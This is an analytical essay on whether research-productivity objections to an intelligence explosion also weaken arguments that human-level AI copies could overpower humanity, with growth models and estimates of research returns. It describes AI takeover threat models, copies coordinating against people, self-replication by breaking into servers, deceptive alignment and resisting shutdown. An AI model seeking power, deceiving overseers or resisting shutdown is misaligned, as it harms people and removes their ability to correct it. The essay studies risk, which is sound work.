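# Do the research bottlenecks that count against an intelligence explosion also count against catastrophe from human-level AI?

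## What are the two arguments, and what does each one assume?

An intelligence explosion is a period in which artificial intelligence (AI) systems improve AI so fast that years of progress fit into months or less. The idea goes back to the 1960s, when the mathematician I. J. Good observed that designing machines is an intellectual task, so a machine far better than people at every such task could design an even better machine. The best-known argument that AI could destroy humanity depends on this idea. Its critics reply that research gets harder as it proceeds, that experiments need scarce computing power, and that nobody can speed up factories, energy supply and mining at will.

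Another argument for catastrophe doesn't assume an intelligence explosion. According to this argument, AI systems no smarter than skilled people could still overpower humanity if enough of them ran at once and worked together against it. The critics raised the research bottlenecks as objections to an explosion, and how much the same bottlenecks weaken this argument depends on what it assumes.

### The explosion argument

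The philosopher David Thorstad rejects the explosion argument, but his *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024) reconstructs it from the writings of the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky. The argument begins with what Thorstad calls the singularity hypothesis, that AI systems will improve themselves at an accelerating rate until they are orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. The result would be superintelligence, a system far better than the best humans at nearly every intellectual task. Bostrom expected this to take anywhere from minutes to a few years. At that pace, the leading project would probably outpace all its rivals, and its system could form what Bostrom calls a singleton, a single decision-making agency at the top of the world order.

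The argument adds two theses about motives to get from power to catastrophe. The orthogonality thesis holds that almost any level of intelligence can serve almost any final goal, so a highly intelligent system need not care about people at all. The instrumental convergence thesis holds that certain intermediate aims, such as staying switched on and acquiring resources, are useful for many different final goals. For example, a system built to prove theorems could use money to buy more computers, and it would have to stay switched on to keep working. If both theses hold, a superintelligent singleton may well have reason to push people aside, and by then nobody could stop it.

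The growth assumption is stronger than the word "accelerating" suggests. If intelligence doubled every two years, which is already exponential growth, a thousandfold increase would take twenty years, and Thorstad points out that most proponents have something faster in mind. Bostrom's model divides the effort that goes into improving a system by the difficulty of improving it, and the result is the rate at which intelligence grows. Suppose the effort rises in proportion to the system's intelligence while the difficulty stays fixed. Growth is then exponential. Bostrom supposes in addition that the difficulty falls as intelligence rises, which makes the growth rate depend on the square of intelligence:

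$$\frac{dI}{dt} \propto \frac{I}{1/I} = I^2$$

This kind of curve, called hyperbolic, reaches infinity at a finite date. With Bostrom's numbers, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, has grown a thousandfold by 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18. The infinity is an artefact of the equation, but the shape of the curve matters because it comes from the assumption that improvement gets easier as it goes on. Much of the case against an intelligence explosion consists of reasons to think that improvement gets harder.

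### The human-level argument

The philosopher David Chalmers presented the explosion argument as a series of stages. Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini describe them in *Artificial Intelligence*, a survey of the arguments for catastrophic risk: first AI at human level, then AI that surpasses most humans, then AI far above any human. Most of the dispute about explosive growth concerns the progression from the first stage to the last.

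Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, made the human-level argument in 2022 in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, an essay on his blog Cold Takes. He accepts that a superintelligence would be dangerous, but argues that human-level AI could be dangerous too.

Human-level AI here means a system that can do roughly any intellectual task that a skilled remote worker can do at a computer. It has no body, and it need not be wiser or more inventive than a good engineer or trader. AI systems in late 2026 are strong at work that a computer can check and weaker at work that takes judgment. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that when METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, asked models to design new evaluations, its staff considered none of the results useful. In *How good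 are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six models on real work tasks at the research institute Epoch AI, and none met Epoch's standard for its employees.

A human-level AI system has an advantage over a human because its owner can copy it. Training a skilled person takes decades and produces only one, whereas an AI system needs expensive training only once, and the computers used to train it can then run several hundred million copies, by Karnofsky's estimate. The copies could do well-paid work and spend the proceeds on hardware to run more copies, until they rivalled humanity in numbers and resources. Karnofsky compares them to a huge population of highly skilled humans on another planet who are trying to bring down civilization over the internet. He thinks people should worry about such a planet, and so should also worry about a large population of AI systems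 without bodies.

Bales and colleagues distinguish "supercapability", where a system might gain power by being far better than people at the tasks that bring power, from "supernumerosity", where a population of systems might gain it through numbers alone. They add that neither is necessary, because people may hand over power to systems they find useful, as when an army lets software control its drones. Karnofsky also relies on people handing over power. He expects companies and governments to use AI systems throughout the economy, so that the systems would already be operating much of the world's machinery by the time of any conflict.

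Karnofsky's argument partly overlaps with the explosion argument. He suggests that the copies could research ways to use computing power more efficiently, which would allow more copies, which could do more research, and so on until their number grows explosively. Objections about research bottlenecks apply to that loop, but not in the same way to the initial population, which runs on computers the developer already has.

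### Seven premises

Karnofsky does not number his steps. Spelled out in full, the human-level argument needs all of the following:

1. Developers build human-level AI systems.
2. Very many copies of these systems run at the same time.
3. The copies are misaligned, which means that they pursue aims that their developers and users did not intend and would reject.
4. The copies act together against people.
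5. Acting together, they can overpower people.
6. People fail to correct the problem in time.
7. The loss is permanent.

These premises are not equally well supported. Karnofsky argues mainly that AI systems would be numerous and could overpower humanity. He asks the reader to suppose that, for whatever reason, they do coordinate to overthrow humanity, and then works out who would win. That is a fair way to isolate one question, but it means the essay offers no case for misalignment and joint action (premises 3 and 4).

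The case for misalignment has to come from elsewhere. Developers train many systems by reinforcement learning, in which a system acts, receives a score and adjusts to score better. Bales and colleagues describe two ways this can go wrong. The score may reward something other than what the designers wanted. One system, rewarded for points in a boat-racing video game, steered in circles collecting them and never finished the race. Or the score may be right, but the system may still learn a goal that matches it only in training. Researchers trained an agent to gather virtual apples and avoid monsters. It learned to pick up shields as protection, and kept doing so in places that had no monsters. The two cases did no harm. They show that a capable system can end up with an aim nobody chose, but this falls far short of showing that it will have an aim worth fighting humanity over. The theses about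 orthogonality and instrumental convergence are supposed to support that further claim.

Both theses have critics. The philosophers Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon argue that a system with general intelligence in the full sense would reflect on its goals and revise the monstrous ones. Bales and colleagues answer that many intelligent people in history have threatened large parts of humanity without revising their goals. A different doubt, which they credit to the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, is harder to dismiss. Future systems will have particular goals, shaped by their training and their makers' intentions, so it matters little what almost any goal would imply. If those goals turn out to be modest or short-term, the theses could be true but irrelevant to the systems that people actually build.

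The argument about human-level AI assumes that many AIs will act together, which the explosion argument hardly needs to assume. A singleton is one agent and has nobody to coordinate with, whereas hundreds of millions of copies working for different owners would have to end up on the same side. Much of Karnofsky's essay depends on this assumption. He considers the objection that many companies and governments would have AI, so rival systems would hold each other in check. He replies that what matters is the total number and resources of AIs compared with those of humans, but this is a good reply only if the AIs do combine.

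Karnofsky expects some warning signs but doubts that they would be enough for people to correct the problem in time. Warning signs also precede civil wars and revolutions, which still break out quickly once the rebels see a chance of winning. Bales and colleagues mention deceptive alignment as a further difficulty, in which a system appears safe during development and becomes dangerous once in use. Karnofsky also doubts that running fewer copies would help. He argues that in a world with plenty of idle computing power, a single system that broke into enough servers could create the other copies itself.

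### Why an objection to one argument can miss the other

Suppose a father does not want his daughter to buy a car because he believes it can do 250 kilometres an hour. A mechanic finds that the engine cannot push it past 120. This answers the father's objection, but not the mother's worry about what the car could do to a pedestrian at 50. If the mechanic had found that the engine would not start, that would have answered both.

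A research bottleneck that keeps AI well short of human level counts against both arguments, because both need human-level systems. One that lets AI reach human level and then slows further progress counts only against the explosion argument. It removes the superintelligence from that argument, and with it most of the reason to expect a singleton, but the human-level argument relies on neither. Both arguments also need misalignment, which bottlenecks don't affect because the two theses about motives don't concern the speed of research.

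Research bottlenecks may still weaken the human-level argument. In the explosion argument, speed gives one system a decisive lead and leaves people no time to react. Without that speed, anyone arguing for catastrophe has to show in some other way that the systems would win and that people would not stop them first, a difficulty that Thorstad raises against every argument of this type. Even a bottleneck that doesn't limit the number of copies can affect whether people correct the problem in time, so each bottleneck needs to be checked against each premise separately.

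### Three grades of catastrophe

"Catastrophe" covers outcomes that differ a great deal, and a bottleneck may count against one of them and hardly against another.

Extinction means that every human dies. Disempowerment means that people permanently lose the ability to decide their collective future, whether or not they die. Billions might live on, even comfortably, in a world that AI systems run for their own purposes. A large but recoverable catastrophe, such as either world war, kills or ruins very many people, possibly on every continent, but the survivors keep or regain control of their affairs. Karnofsky cites the world wars as evidence that civilization is robust, since it went through both without seeming to come close to collapse.

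Writers on the two sides do not all discuss the same outcome. Thorstad discusses existential catastrophe, which Bostrom defines to include extinction and any permanent and drastic destruction of humanity's potential. Karnofsky uses "defeat" to mean that AI systems could kill, enslave or forcibly contain everyone, which covers both extinction and disempowerment. Bales and colleagues use "catastrophic risk" more broadly, for globally devastating harm as well as threats to human existence, autonomy or potential. A critic who shows that existential catastrophe is unlikely may therefore have given little reason to think that catastrophe in this broader sense is unlikely.

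The grades also depend on the seven premises in different ways. If the first six hold but the loss isn't permanent, the result is a recoverable catastrophe. A disaster of that size could also follow from weaker premises, since a fraction of the copies might do enormous damage in a failed attempt. Disempowerment requires the systems to win and to keep what they have won. Extinction probably requires the greatest physical means. Systems that still depended on people to run power stations and repair computers would destroy their own support by killing everyone, though they could perhaps rule those people by threats or bribery.

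## Do the critics claim that their objections reach human-level AI?

Some critics claim that their objections reach human-level AI, but Thorstad does not. He notes that earlier critics mostly either questioned whether "general intelligence" is a coherent idea or denied that AI would reach human level any time soon. If AI stays well below human level, the argument for catastrophe from human-level AI fails at its first premise. Thorstad regards both positions as controversial. He grants, for the sake of argument, that general intelligence is a coherent idea and that AI may come close to human level, but he disputes the explosive growth that Chalmers and Bostrom expect to follow.

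### Five reasons to doubt explosive growth

Thorstad gives five reasons to doubt that AI could keep improving itself at an accelerating rate until it left people far behind:

- Accelerating growth over many orders of magnitude is so unusual that people should expect it only on very strong evidence.
- Good ideas become harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones.
- A single step that nobody can speed up, such as building a chip factory, can hold back the whole process.
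- Physical limits, including energy, heat and eventually the size of atoms, close off ways of improving hardware.
- Intelligence seems to grow much more slowly than the computing power behind it, so exponential growth in hardware would not bring exponential growth in intelligence.

The demand for strong evidence could apply to any dramatic prediction, including that human-level AI would overpower humanity. But a critic would first have to show that this prediction is as improbable, before weighing the evidence, as an intelligence explosion.

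The other reasons concern the pace of improvement. Thorstad himself writes that one of them, falling research productivity, may not seriously threaten research that goes "a hop, skip or a jump beyond current knowledge". It does threaten research that has to improve AI by many orders of magnitude, because a small loss at each step compounds over many steps. Nobody knows exactly how far today's systems are from human level, but they are much closer to it than to being thousands of times more intelligent than a person.

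Thorstad also thinks AI is likely to improve, as Bostrom suggests, by running on faster, more powerful or more numerous machines, though he expects hardware progress to slow. He denies only that these improvements would set off an intelligence explosion. This helps Karnofsky's argument about human-level AI, which doesn't need an explosion, because more machines can run more copies of the same system.

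Thorstad's comparison with human population growth shows the difference. The world's population rose from 1.6 billion in 1900 to 4 billion in 1975, and one model from that period predicted an infinite population by 2026. In the 2019 United Nations projection he cites, the population levels off at about 11 billion by 2100. He rightly takes this as a warning against projecting rapid growth forward. Yet 11 billion is almost seven times the population of 1900. Someone who fears a hostile population of AI systems has to ask how large it would get, and it could get very large without its growth accelerating forever.

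### Three hurdles for arguments without an explosion

Near the end of his paper, Thorstad discusses attempts to argue for existential risk without the singularity hypothesis, naming Joe Carlsmith, Ajeya Cotra, and Richard Ngo and Adam Bales. He says that these efforts are generally commendable if he is right about the hypothesis, but that they face three hurdles that Bostrom and Yudkowsky's argument does not.

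One difficulty is showing that AI systems could form a singleton. If powerful systems emerge slowly, rival projects have more time to compete, and people have more time to learn about the systems and react. The human-level argument doesn't require a singleton, but it faces a similar difficulty because it requires the copies to act together before people correct the problem.

The argument must also show that AI systems would have enough power to cause an existential catastrophe. Carlsmith replaces Bostrom's "cognitive superpowers" with more ordinary abilities and assets: hacking, money, coordination, social influence and access to weapons. Thorstad complains that Carlsmith says too little about how these would let AI systems permanently disempower humanity by 2070, and wants a much more detailed account. Citing the philosopher Toby Ord, he points out that even someone who used every existing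 nuclear weapon to try to kill everyone would probably fall far short of existential catastrophe. It is therefore not enough to show that rogue systems could cause a financial crash, manipulate people or misfire weapons.

The nuclear comparison is stronger evidence against extinction than against disempowerment, because survivors of a nuclear war could rebuild once the arsenals ran out, whereas a hostile population of AI systems could keep interfering with any survivors. It is no evidence against a large but recoverable catastrophe, since a nuclear war would be one.

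The remaining step is to show that anyone needs to act now. If the threat is distant, safety research on today's systems may be useless for the systems that matter later, just as safety methods for older rule-based programs might be useless for today's AI. Future generations may also know more about the problem, have more money to spend on it and face fewer urgent problems such as extreme poverty. But ruling out an explosion doesn't by itself put the threat far in the future, because human-level AI would come before the explosion. Bales and colleagues report that in January 2024 the forecasting site Metaculus gave 2032 as the expected date for human-level AI. If that is roughly right, the problem can't be left to future generations.

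All three hurdles are burdens of proof. Doubts about explosive growth remove one argument that AI systems could overpower people, but they don't rule out the possibility. Defenders of the human-level argument still have to meet those burdens with other evidence.

### Thorstad's later remarks

In Into AI Safety's *Against 'The Singularity' w/ Dr. David Thorstad*, a podcast interview recorded in October 2025, Thorstad said he chose the singularity hypothesis because, around 2021, he wanted to answer an argument for existential risk and this was the only one that serious philosophers had developed enough for him to respond to. It was already losing popularity. He recalled that people had begun to think other arguments were improving, and that there might be many reasons to be concerned about AI that had nothing to do with an intelligence explosion.

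He was describing how other people's views had changed, and it isn't clear that he agrees with them, so this may not be a concession. Elsewhere in the interview he names AI as the existential risk that people have exaggerated most. He has also written a separate paper against arguments that AI systems would seek power. He would have had less reason to write it if his objections to explosive growth had already answered those arguments.

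He was less patient with people who now defend a "weak" singularity hypothesis, on which AI progress need not accelerate or go far beyond human level. He called this "an entirely different claim that needs an entirely different discussion" and said its defenders were backing away from what proponents originally said. As evidence, he pointed to a 2012 anthology whose editors included both accelerating growth and a fundamental break in human history in their definition.

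That complaint is fair against anyone who changes the definition mid-debate, but Karnofsky says openly that he is arguing from human-level AI. And if the weaker claim needs its own discussion, objections to the stronger claim can't settle it.

Thorstad also argues that people who say their case doesn't need an intelligence explosion sometimes rely on one anyway. Many of them believe that preventing existential catastrophe matters more than almost anything else because it would protect a vast future. That belief requires the danger to be temporary. If the risk were 20 percent in every century, humanity would have only about a one in ten chance of surviving the next ten centuries, so preventing one catastrophe would protect a fairly short future. Their view therefore depends on the time of perils hypothesis, which holds that the risk is high now but will fall by several orders of magnitude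 and stay low. The most popular reason for expecting such a fall is that extremely intelligent AI would protect humanity from other dangers, and Thorstad thinks that reason depends on a singularity.

This may be a good objection to ranking AI risk above every other cause. But it concerns how much preventing a catastrophe would be worth to people in the distant future, and doesn't make one less likely. People alive today would have good reason to avoid being overpowered even if humanity had only a few centuries left.

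Thorstad is wary of confident predictions from sceptics too. He warned that people who say AI will never do a particular thing may see it done six months later. This is a problem for anyone who answers the human-level argument by denying its first premise. Bales and colleagues similarly note that machine learning has moved beyond many of the approaches that the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus criticised in the 1960s and 1970s.

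### Power-seeking without an explosion

Bales and colleagues treat the singularity hypothesis and what they call the problem of power-seeking as separate arguments. They build the power-seeking argument by answering four questions: why AI systems might seek power, how they might get it, why this could lead to catastrophe, and why people would build such systems anyway.

Superintelligence appears only in the answer to how AI systems might get power, where it is one possibility alongside the systems being numerous and people handing power to them voluntarily. The other answers don't depend on how fast research goes. Systems might seek power because it is useful for many goals, and catastrophe might follow because they would compete with people for resources and influence. People might build them anyway because companies and governments are competing with one another, or because some people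 don't take the danger seriously.

The two arguments are connected, because an intelligence explosion could be either a result of power-seeking or a cause of it. A misaligned system might improve itself to better achieve its goals, and this could start an explosion. Or people trying to build better systems could start an explosion that produces misaligned systems far more capable than humans.

The legal scholar Peter Salib doubts that AI systems would want to improve themselves. He argues that a system may be unable to control the goals of its improved successor, so it may see self-improvement as a threat. If Salib is right, one route to an intelligence explosion becomes less likely. But a system that avoids improving itself could still want money and resist being switched off.

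The power-seeking argument could still be unsound even if it is separate from the intelligence explosion argument. Bales and colleagues say that both arguments are meant to show that their conclusions are plausible, not to prove them, and they consider the main questions unsettled. The AI researcher Eric Drexler argues that people could build advanced AI that has no goals in the relevant sense, which would undermine the power-seeking argument no matter how fast AI research progresses.

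### Replies that accept slower growth

Several replies to Thorstad defend explosive growth directly, and their arguments depend on how quickly research gets harder. Others accept at least part of his case but argue that AI could still be dangerous.

In a comment on *Summary: Against the Singularity Hypothesis*, an Effective Altruism Forum post summarizing Thorstad's working paper, a reader agrees with Thorstad that "intelligence" is too vague to support tight arguments, and suggests looking at the total amount of intellectual work instead. AI systems could do orders of magnitude more of it than people even if no system were orders of magnitude smarter than a person. For example, if a year's worth of skilled work by AI costs $10,000, a budget of $10 billion buys a million years of work. If the price falls to $100, the same budget buys a hundred million years of work from systems no smarter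 than before.

Another reader asked why growth would have to continue for long, since people could lose control as soon as they were no longer the smartest agents in the world. The reply in the thread compared a short period of acceleration to the growth of the human population between 1800 and 2000, which was impressive but hardly like crossing the edge of a black hole. This is a reason to keep the word "singularity" for something more extreme, but it doesn't address whether people would still be in control afterwards.

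The reply about total work assumes that more copies get more done. In the online discussion of Kirk-Giannini and Davidson's *Rebooting the Singularity* (2025), which defends the singularity hypothesis, one reader objected that running two AI systems is not like hiring two researchers, because identical copies don't bring different ideas and training. Kirk-Giannini answered that copies of a talented engineer could retrain and come up with new ideas. He added that a company hiring more and more humans has to settle for weaker candidates, whereas every copy is as good as the original. The reader accepted that a few copies would help, but replied that a company staffed entirely by copies of one engineer would share all her blind spots, so adding copies would help less and less. Both have a point, and we can't assume that a million copies are worth exactly as much as a million different researchers.

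Kirk-Giannini and Davidson reply differently in the paper itself, by distinguishing a weak version of the singularity hypothesis from a strong one. They argue that the weak version is nearly as worrying for AI safety and much easier to defend. *What remains of the singularity hypothesis?*, another paper on the recent criticism, also gives up the most extreme scenarios as highly improbable, but maintains that self-improvement could still change AI systems in ways that matter for safety within a short time.

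A modest speed-up could matter. Suppose AI research makes five years' worth of progress in one year and then returns to its old pace. Safety tests designed at the start of the year might be out of date by the end, and a law that took two years to pass would come too late, even though the speed-up would not produce a system thousands of times more intelligent than a person.

However, unlike the human-level argument, this reply depends on research speeding up at least for a while, so evidence about bottlenecks can count against it.

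### Who relies on superintelligence?

The argument that Thorstad attributes to Bostrom and Yudkowsky depends on superintelligence. Yudkowsky's later book with Nate Soares, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), is also about superintelligence. Karnofsky's and Carlsmith's arguments don't require AI that powerful. Bales and colleagues report that Carlsmith put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2070 at more than 10 percent, and people already have, to some degree, the abilities that Thorstad lists from Carlsmith's argument.

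Cotra's 2020 report is a less clear case. Thorstad includes it among the arguments for existential risk that don't rely on the singularity hypothesis. But as Bales and colleagues describe it, the report estimates how much computing power it would take to train a human-level system and when developers are likely to use that much. This helps to show when such systems might arrive, and so how urgent the problem is, but not that they could defeat anyone.

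An argument can also rely on superintelligence without relying on an explosion, because ordinary research might produce superintelligence over several decades. In a 2023 survey that Bales and colleagues cite, AI researchers gave a 50 percent chance that general-purpose AI would surpass people by 2047. Someone can accept all of Thorstad's doubts about explosive growth and still worry about superintelligence, but they can't assume that it will arrive too suddenly for anyone to prepare.

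## What does falling research productivity rule out?

Thorstad's best-documented reason to doubt explosive growth is that good ideas become harder to find. Thorstad compares research to fishing in a pond that nobody restocks. The first fish caught are in shallow water and bite easily. The rest are deeper and shrewder, so the time between catches grows from minutes to hours to weeks. Many social scientists expect research productivity, the progress that a fixed amount of research effort brings, to fall as a field matures.

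### The evidence from drugs, crops and chips

In the 1950s, every billion dollars of drug research, adjusted for inflation, led to more than forty drugs approved in the US, but by the 2000s it led to less than one. Rich countries raised their spending on agricultural research by over 60 percent between 1971 and 1991, yet growth in crop yields fell by 15 percent.

Thorstad's main example is the computer chip, and the estimate of how far research productivity has fallen comes from *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* by Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017). They treated Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years, as steady growth of 35 percent a year. To measure research effort, they added up the research spending of 30 semiconductor firms and 11 equipment makers and divided it by the wages of highly skilled workers, which gives the number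 of researchers the money could have hired. Between 1971 and 2014 that number rose eighteen-fold while chips kept improving at about the same rate, so research productivity fell eighteen-fold, halving roughly every ten years. The factor depends on whose spending is counted, and ranges from 8 on their narrowest measure of the whole industry to 26 on their broadest. The peer-reviewed version, by Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), keeps the figure of eighteen.

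Research productivity has fallen outside the chip industry too. Bloom and colleagues estimate that it has fallen 41-fold across the US economy since the 1930s. But the years of life saved per clinical trial on cancer rose between 1975 and the mid-1980s before falling steeply, so ideas may get easier to find early in a field's history.

Equitable Growth's *Must-Read*, a short comment on the study, objects to the word "harder". After 25 doublings, chips are about 32 million times as dense as they were in the early 1970s. The next doubling would add about 32 million times the original density, while the first added that density only once. It would be odd if both took the same number of people. Bloom and colleagues partly agree, and say that a more accurate title would ask whether exponential growth is getting harder to achieve.

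This doesn't help the case for an intelligence explosion, which needs growth that is at least exponential, but it matters for the human-level argument, which doesn't. The chip data that show an eighteen-fold fall in research productivity also show that chips became more than a million times denser over the same period.

Thorstad sees "a sliver of truth" in the suggestion that AI researchers could escape falling productivity. One reason research slows down is that people have to learn more and more before they can contribute, and AI systems are good at absorbing large amounts of knowledge. But he argues that productivity falls mainly because, once the easy discoveries have been made, only difficult ones remain for human and AI researchers alike. That seems right, and many defenders of explosive growth accept it and include falling productivity in their models. They think AI research could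 still speed up because the number of researchers could grow faster than the problems get harder.

### When can research speed up anyway?

The number of researchers in the United States took about seventy years to grow a hundredfold. Once AI systems do the research, better software could increase the research workforce directly, and a hundredfold increase might take months or years. This comparison comes from *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026), a policy paper by twenty-two researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and senior staff at OpenAI and Anthropic. Its supplement sets out the standard model, which economists originally developed to study economic growth.

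Let *A* stand for the quality of AI software, for example how much work a fixed set of computers can do with it. Let *E* stand for the amount of research labour. The speed at which software improves is then

$$\frac{dA}{dt} = A^{1-\beta}E^{\lambda}$$

The number λ (lambda) describes what extra researchers add. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. If it is below 1, they get in each other's way or duplicate each other's work, and doubling their number brings less than double the progress. The number β (beta) describes how quickly ideas get harder to find. Dividing both sides by *A* makes its role easier to see, because the left side becomes the growth rate:

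$$\frac{1}{A}\frac{dA}{dt} = A^{-\beta}E^{\lambda}$$

If the number of researchers stays the same and β is above zero, growth slows as software improves. Each doubling of software quality divides the growth rate by $2^{\beta}$.

Now suppose that AI systems do all the research. If a software improvement halves the computing power needed to run one AI researcher, the same computers can run twice as many. Research labour is then proportional to software quality, or $E = kA$, where *k* is a constant. Improvements in training work differently, because they produce a more capable system from the same computers and not more copies of the old one. Chan and colleagues have to assume that the extra capability is worth a proportional number of extra researchers, and they admit that this is questionable. With that assumption, the growth rate becomes

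$$\frac{1}{A}\frac{dA}{dt} = k^{\lambda}A^{\lambda-\beta}$$

Each doubling of software quality now doubles the workforce, which multiplies the growth rate by $2^{\lambda}$. It also uses up easy ideas, which divides the growth rate by $2^{\beta}$. Economists call the ratio $\lambda/\beta$ the returns to research effort, $r$. Growth speeds up if $r$ is above 1, stays constant if $r$ is exactly 1 and gradually slows if $r$ is below 1. The model leaves out other possible shortages, such as computing power for experiments.

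Falling research productivity doesn't rule out an explosion by itself. Any β above zero means that productivity falls as software improves, but growth can still accelerate as long as β is smaller than λ. For chips, Bloom and colleagues compare a fall in productivity of about 7 percent a year with growth in chip density of 35 percent a year, which gives a β of only 0.2, assuming as they do that λ is 1. If every doubling of chip density had also doubled the number of chip researchers, *r* would have been 5 and progress would have accelerated greatly. In reality, firms had to pay for the extra researchers. Productivity fell so far because firms kept hiring them, even though diminishing returns were much milder than in most of the other cases.

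Other fields look much worse for an explosion. For the whole economy β is 3.4, which would make *r* about 0.3, and for most crops β is between 2.5 and 7.2. These numbers don't carry over exactly to AI, because Bloom and colleagues count spending on equipment as research effort and Chan and colleagues count only labour, which makes *r* lower. Still, the field matters a lot, since full automation could set off an explosion if AI software improves like chips but not if it improves like corn.

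### How large are the returns in AI research?

In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Epoch AI, 2025), Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill tried to measure this for AI itself, looking at computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models. They used the number of published papers as a measure of research effort and compared its growth with estimates of how fast software had improved. If software quality doubles twice while research effort doubles once, *r* is 2.

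Ho and Whitfill's central estimates of *r* for the three fields run from 1.2 to 1.9, all above the threshold, but the uncertainty is large. They consider it 90 percent likely that *r* for language models is between about 1.07 and 3.21. The equivalent ranges for the other two fields are 0.73 to 2.09 and 0.38 to 2.71, which allow for either an explosion or a rapid slowdown.

Ho and Whitfill also estimated *r* without counting papers. By their estimates, OpenAI's spending on computing power grew about 3.7-fold a year between 2022 and 2025 and its staff about 2.3-fold, while language-model software became about three times as efficient each year. They give computing power two-thirds of the weight, which makes *r* about 0.96. They add that a standard adjustment for the scarcity of computing power for experiments would bring all their estimates below 1.

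There are several reasons to think the estimates based on papers are too high. They come from years in which computing power grew very quickly, and some software improvements help only at large scale. The transformer, the design behind modern language models, brings large gains when developers train with plenty of computing power but fairly small gains when they have little. Some of the apparent improvement in research may therefore come from greater computing power. The model also puts no limit on how much work researchers can do in parallel. Taken literally, it implies that infinitely many researchers could make infinite progress in five minutes. In practice, researchers have to wait for experiments to finish, and some discoveries depend on earlier ones. Economists have tested the model on growth of a few percent a year, very far from the conditions of an intelligence explosion.

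There are also reasons to think the estimates are too low. Most leave out improvements made after a model's initial training and better software for letting models use tools. Ho and Whitfill point out that academic research has probably grown more slowly than research at AI companies. Counting it would reduce the measured growth in research effort for the same progress, which would raise *r*. A more capable system may also be worth more than a proportional number of extra researchers, since even a huge number of mediocre researchers may not replace one genius.

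Paper counts are a poor measure of research effort, and the error could go either way. Language-model researchers borrowed an important technique from computer vision, for example, and a count of language papers misses that work. But if Ho and Whitfill counted all vision papers too, they would include many that have nothing to do with language models. So *r* could plausibly be on either side of 1. The central estimates somewhat favor those who expect acceleration, but they are too weak to support an argument that depends on it.

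### A fast case and a slow one

Chan and colleagues work out what would happen if the central estimates were right. Averaged across the three fields, λ is 1.40 and β is 1.01, so *r* is about 1.39. They assume the first doubling of software quality takes 4.5 months, roughly as long as software improvements have recently taken to double training efficiency. Each later doubling would take 76 percent as long as the one before. Nine doublings would take about 17 months, and progress would then be more than ten times as fast as at the start.

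This also answers Thorstad's point about compounding losses. After nine doublings, falling productivity alone would have cut the growth rate by a factor of about 545. But the workforce has also grown 512-fold, which with λ at 1.40 raises the growth rate about 6,200-fold, more than offsetting the loss.

Suppose instead that λ is 0.5 and β is 1. Then *r* is 0.5, which is pessimistic but within the widest of Ho and Whitfill's ranges. Each doubling takes 1.41 times as long as the one before. If the first again takes 4.5 months, the second takes 6.4 and the third takes 9. The table compares the two cases.

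| Doublings of software quality | Total improvement | Time if λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01 | Time if λ = 0.5 and β = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2-fold | 4.5 months | 4.5 months |
| 3 | 8-fold | 11 months | 20 months |
| 6 | 64-fold | 15 months | 6 years |
| 9 | 512-fold | 17 months | 20 years |

The first three doublings take 11 months in the faster case and 20 months in the slower one. Nine doublings take 17 months in the faster case and almost 20 years in the slower one. An argument that requires software to become hundreds of times better within a year or two therefore requires *r* to be above 1, but an argument that requires it to become only eight times better does not, provided that it allows a little more time.

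Neither set of numbers is a forecast. If the equation held forever, the fast case would reach infinite quality after about 19 months, which is impossible. Chan and colleagues say that *r* must eventually fall below 1 as software approaches physical and computational limits, though nobody knows how far away those limits are. The fast case also depends on a λ of 1.40, which is suspicious because it means that doubling the number of researchers would more than double the speed of progress, although researchers usually get in each other's way. Ho and Whitfill themselves call such values unrealistic, but hope that the ratio of λ to β is more reliable than either number alone.

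But even if *r* is above 1, the 17-month estimate is uncertain, because the speed of an explosion depends on the difference between λ and β rather than their ratio. If both numbers are half as large, *r* is still 1.39, but each doubling takes 87 percent as long as the last instead of 76 percent. Nine doublings then take about 25 months instead of 17, and progress ends up a little over three times as fast as at the start instead of more than ten times.

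Both cases also leave out growth in computing power. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, which simulates a similar process, attributes half of recent AI progress to more computing power and half to better software. If computing power stopped growing when AI took over the research, overall progress would start at about half its recent pace, unless the new workforce sped up software research immediately. If computing power kept growing, progress would be faster, even in the slow case.

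### What remains of the objection near human level?

The condition on *r* applies only after AI systems have taken over all the work of AI research. If *r* is below 1, progress will fade after that point, but developers could still reach it. A system that can do everything an AI researcher does at a computer may lack some skills that other remote workers have, but it would be close to human-level AI as defined here. A critic who relies on a low *r* has therefore assumed something very like the first premise of the human-level argument.

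Falling productivity can still make it harder to reach human level. Until AI does the research, companies have to keep progress going by hiring people and buying computers, and their staff can't keep growing 2.3-fold a year for long. This could cause a considerable delay if human level is still many doublings away, but if it is only a few doublings away, Thorstad's concession about "a hop, skip or a jump" applies. The fall in chip research productivity doesn't show how near human-level AI is.

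The objection doesn't affect the initial population of copies, which could also grow without an explosion. In the slow case, software becomes eight times better in about 20 months. If *A* measures how efficiently computers run a finished system, the same hardware can then run eight times as many copies, none of them smarter than the original. If *A* measures the efficiency of training, the gain makes training better or reduces the compute it needs, and the number of copies need not rise. Chan and colleagues use the 4.5-month figure for training and say that running efficiency may be improving faster.

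The objection does weaken Karnofsky's loop, in which the copies do research that makes room for more copies, because their number can explode only if *r* is above 1. In the slow case, the number of copies still grows eightfold within two years, but the next eightfold increase takes almost five years and the one after that more than thirteen. With a β of 3.4, as in the economy as a whole, and a λ of 1, even the first eightfold increase would take about thirteen years. These numbers weaken an argument that relies on software research to turn a small population of AI systems into an enormous one, but not an argument that the starting population is already large enough to be dangerous.

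Falling productivity also limits what the copies could invent. If they needed a new kind of weapon or a major advance in biology to overpower people, they would face the same shortage of easy discoveries that has made drug research expensive. Adding researchers could partly make up for this shortage, but less so in fields where β is high. Plans that rely on existing methods, such as breaking into computers, earning money or manipulating people, would depend less on new discoveries.

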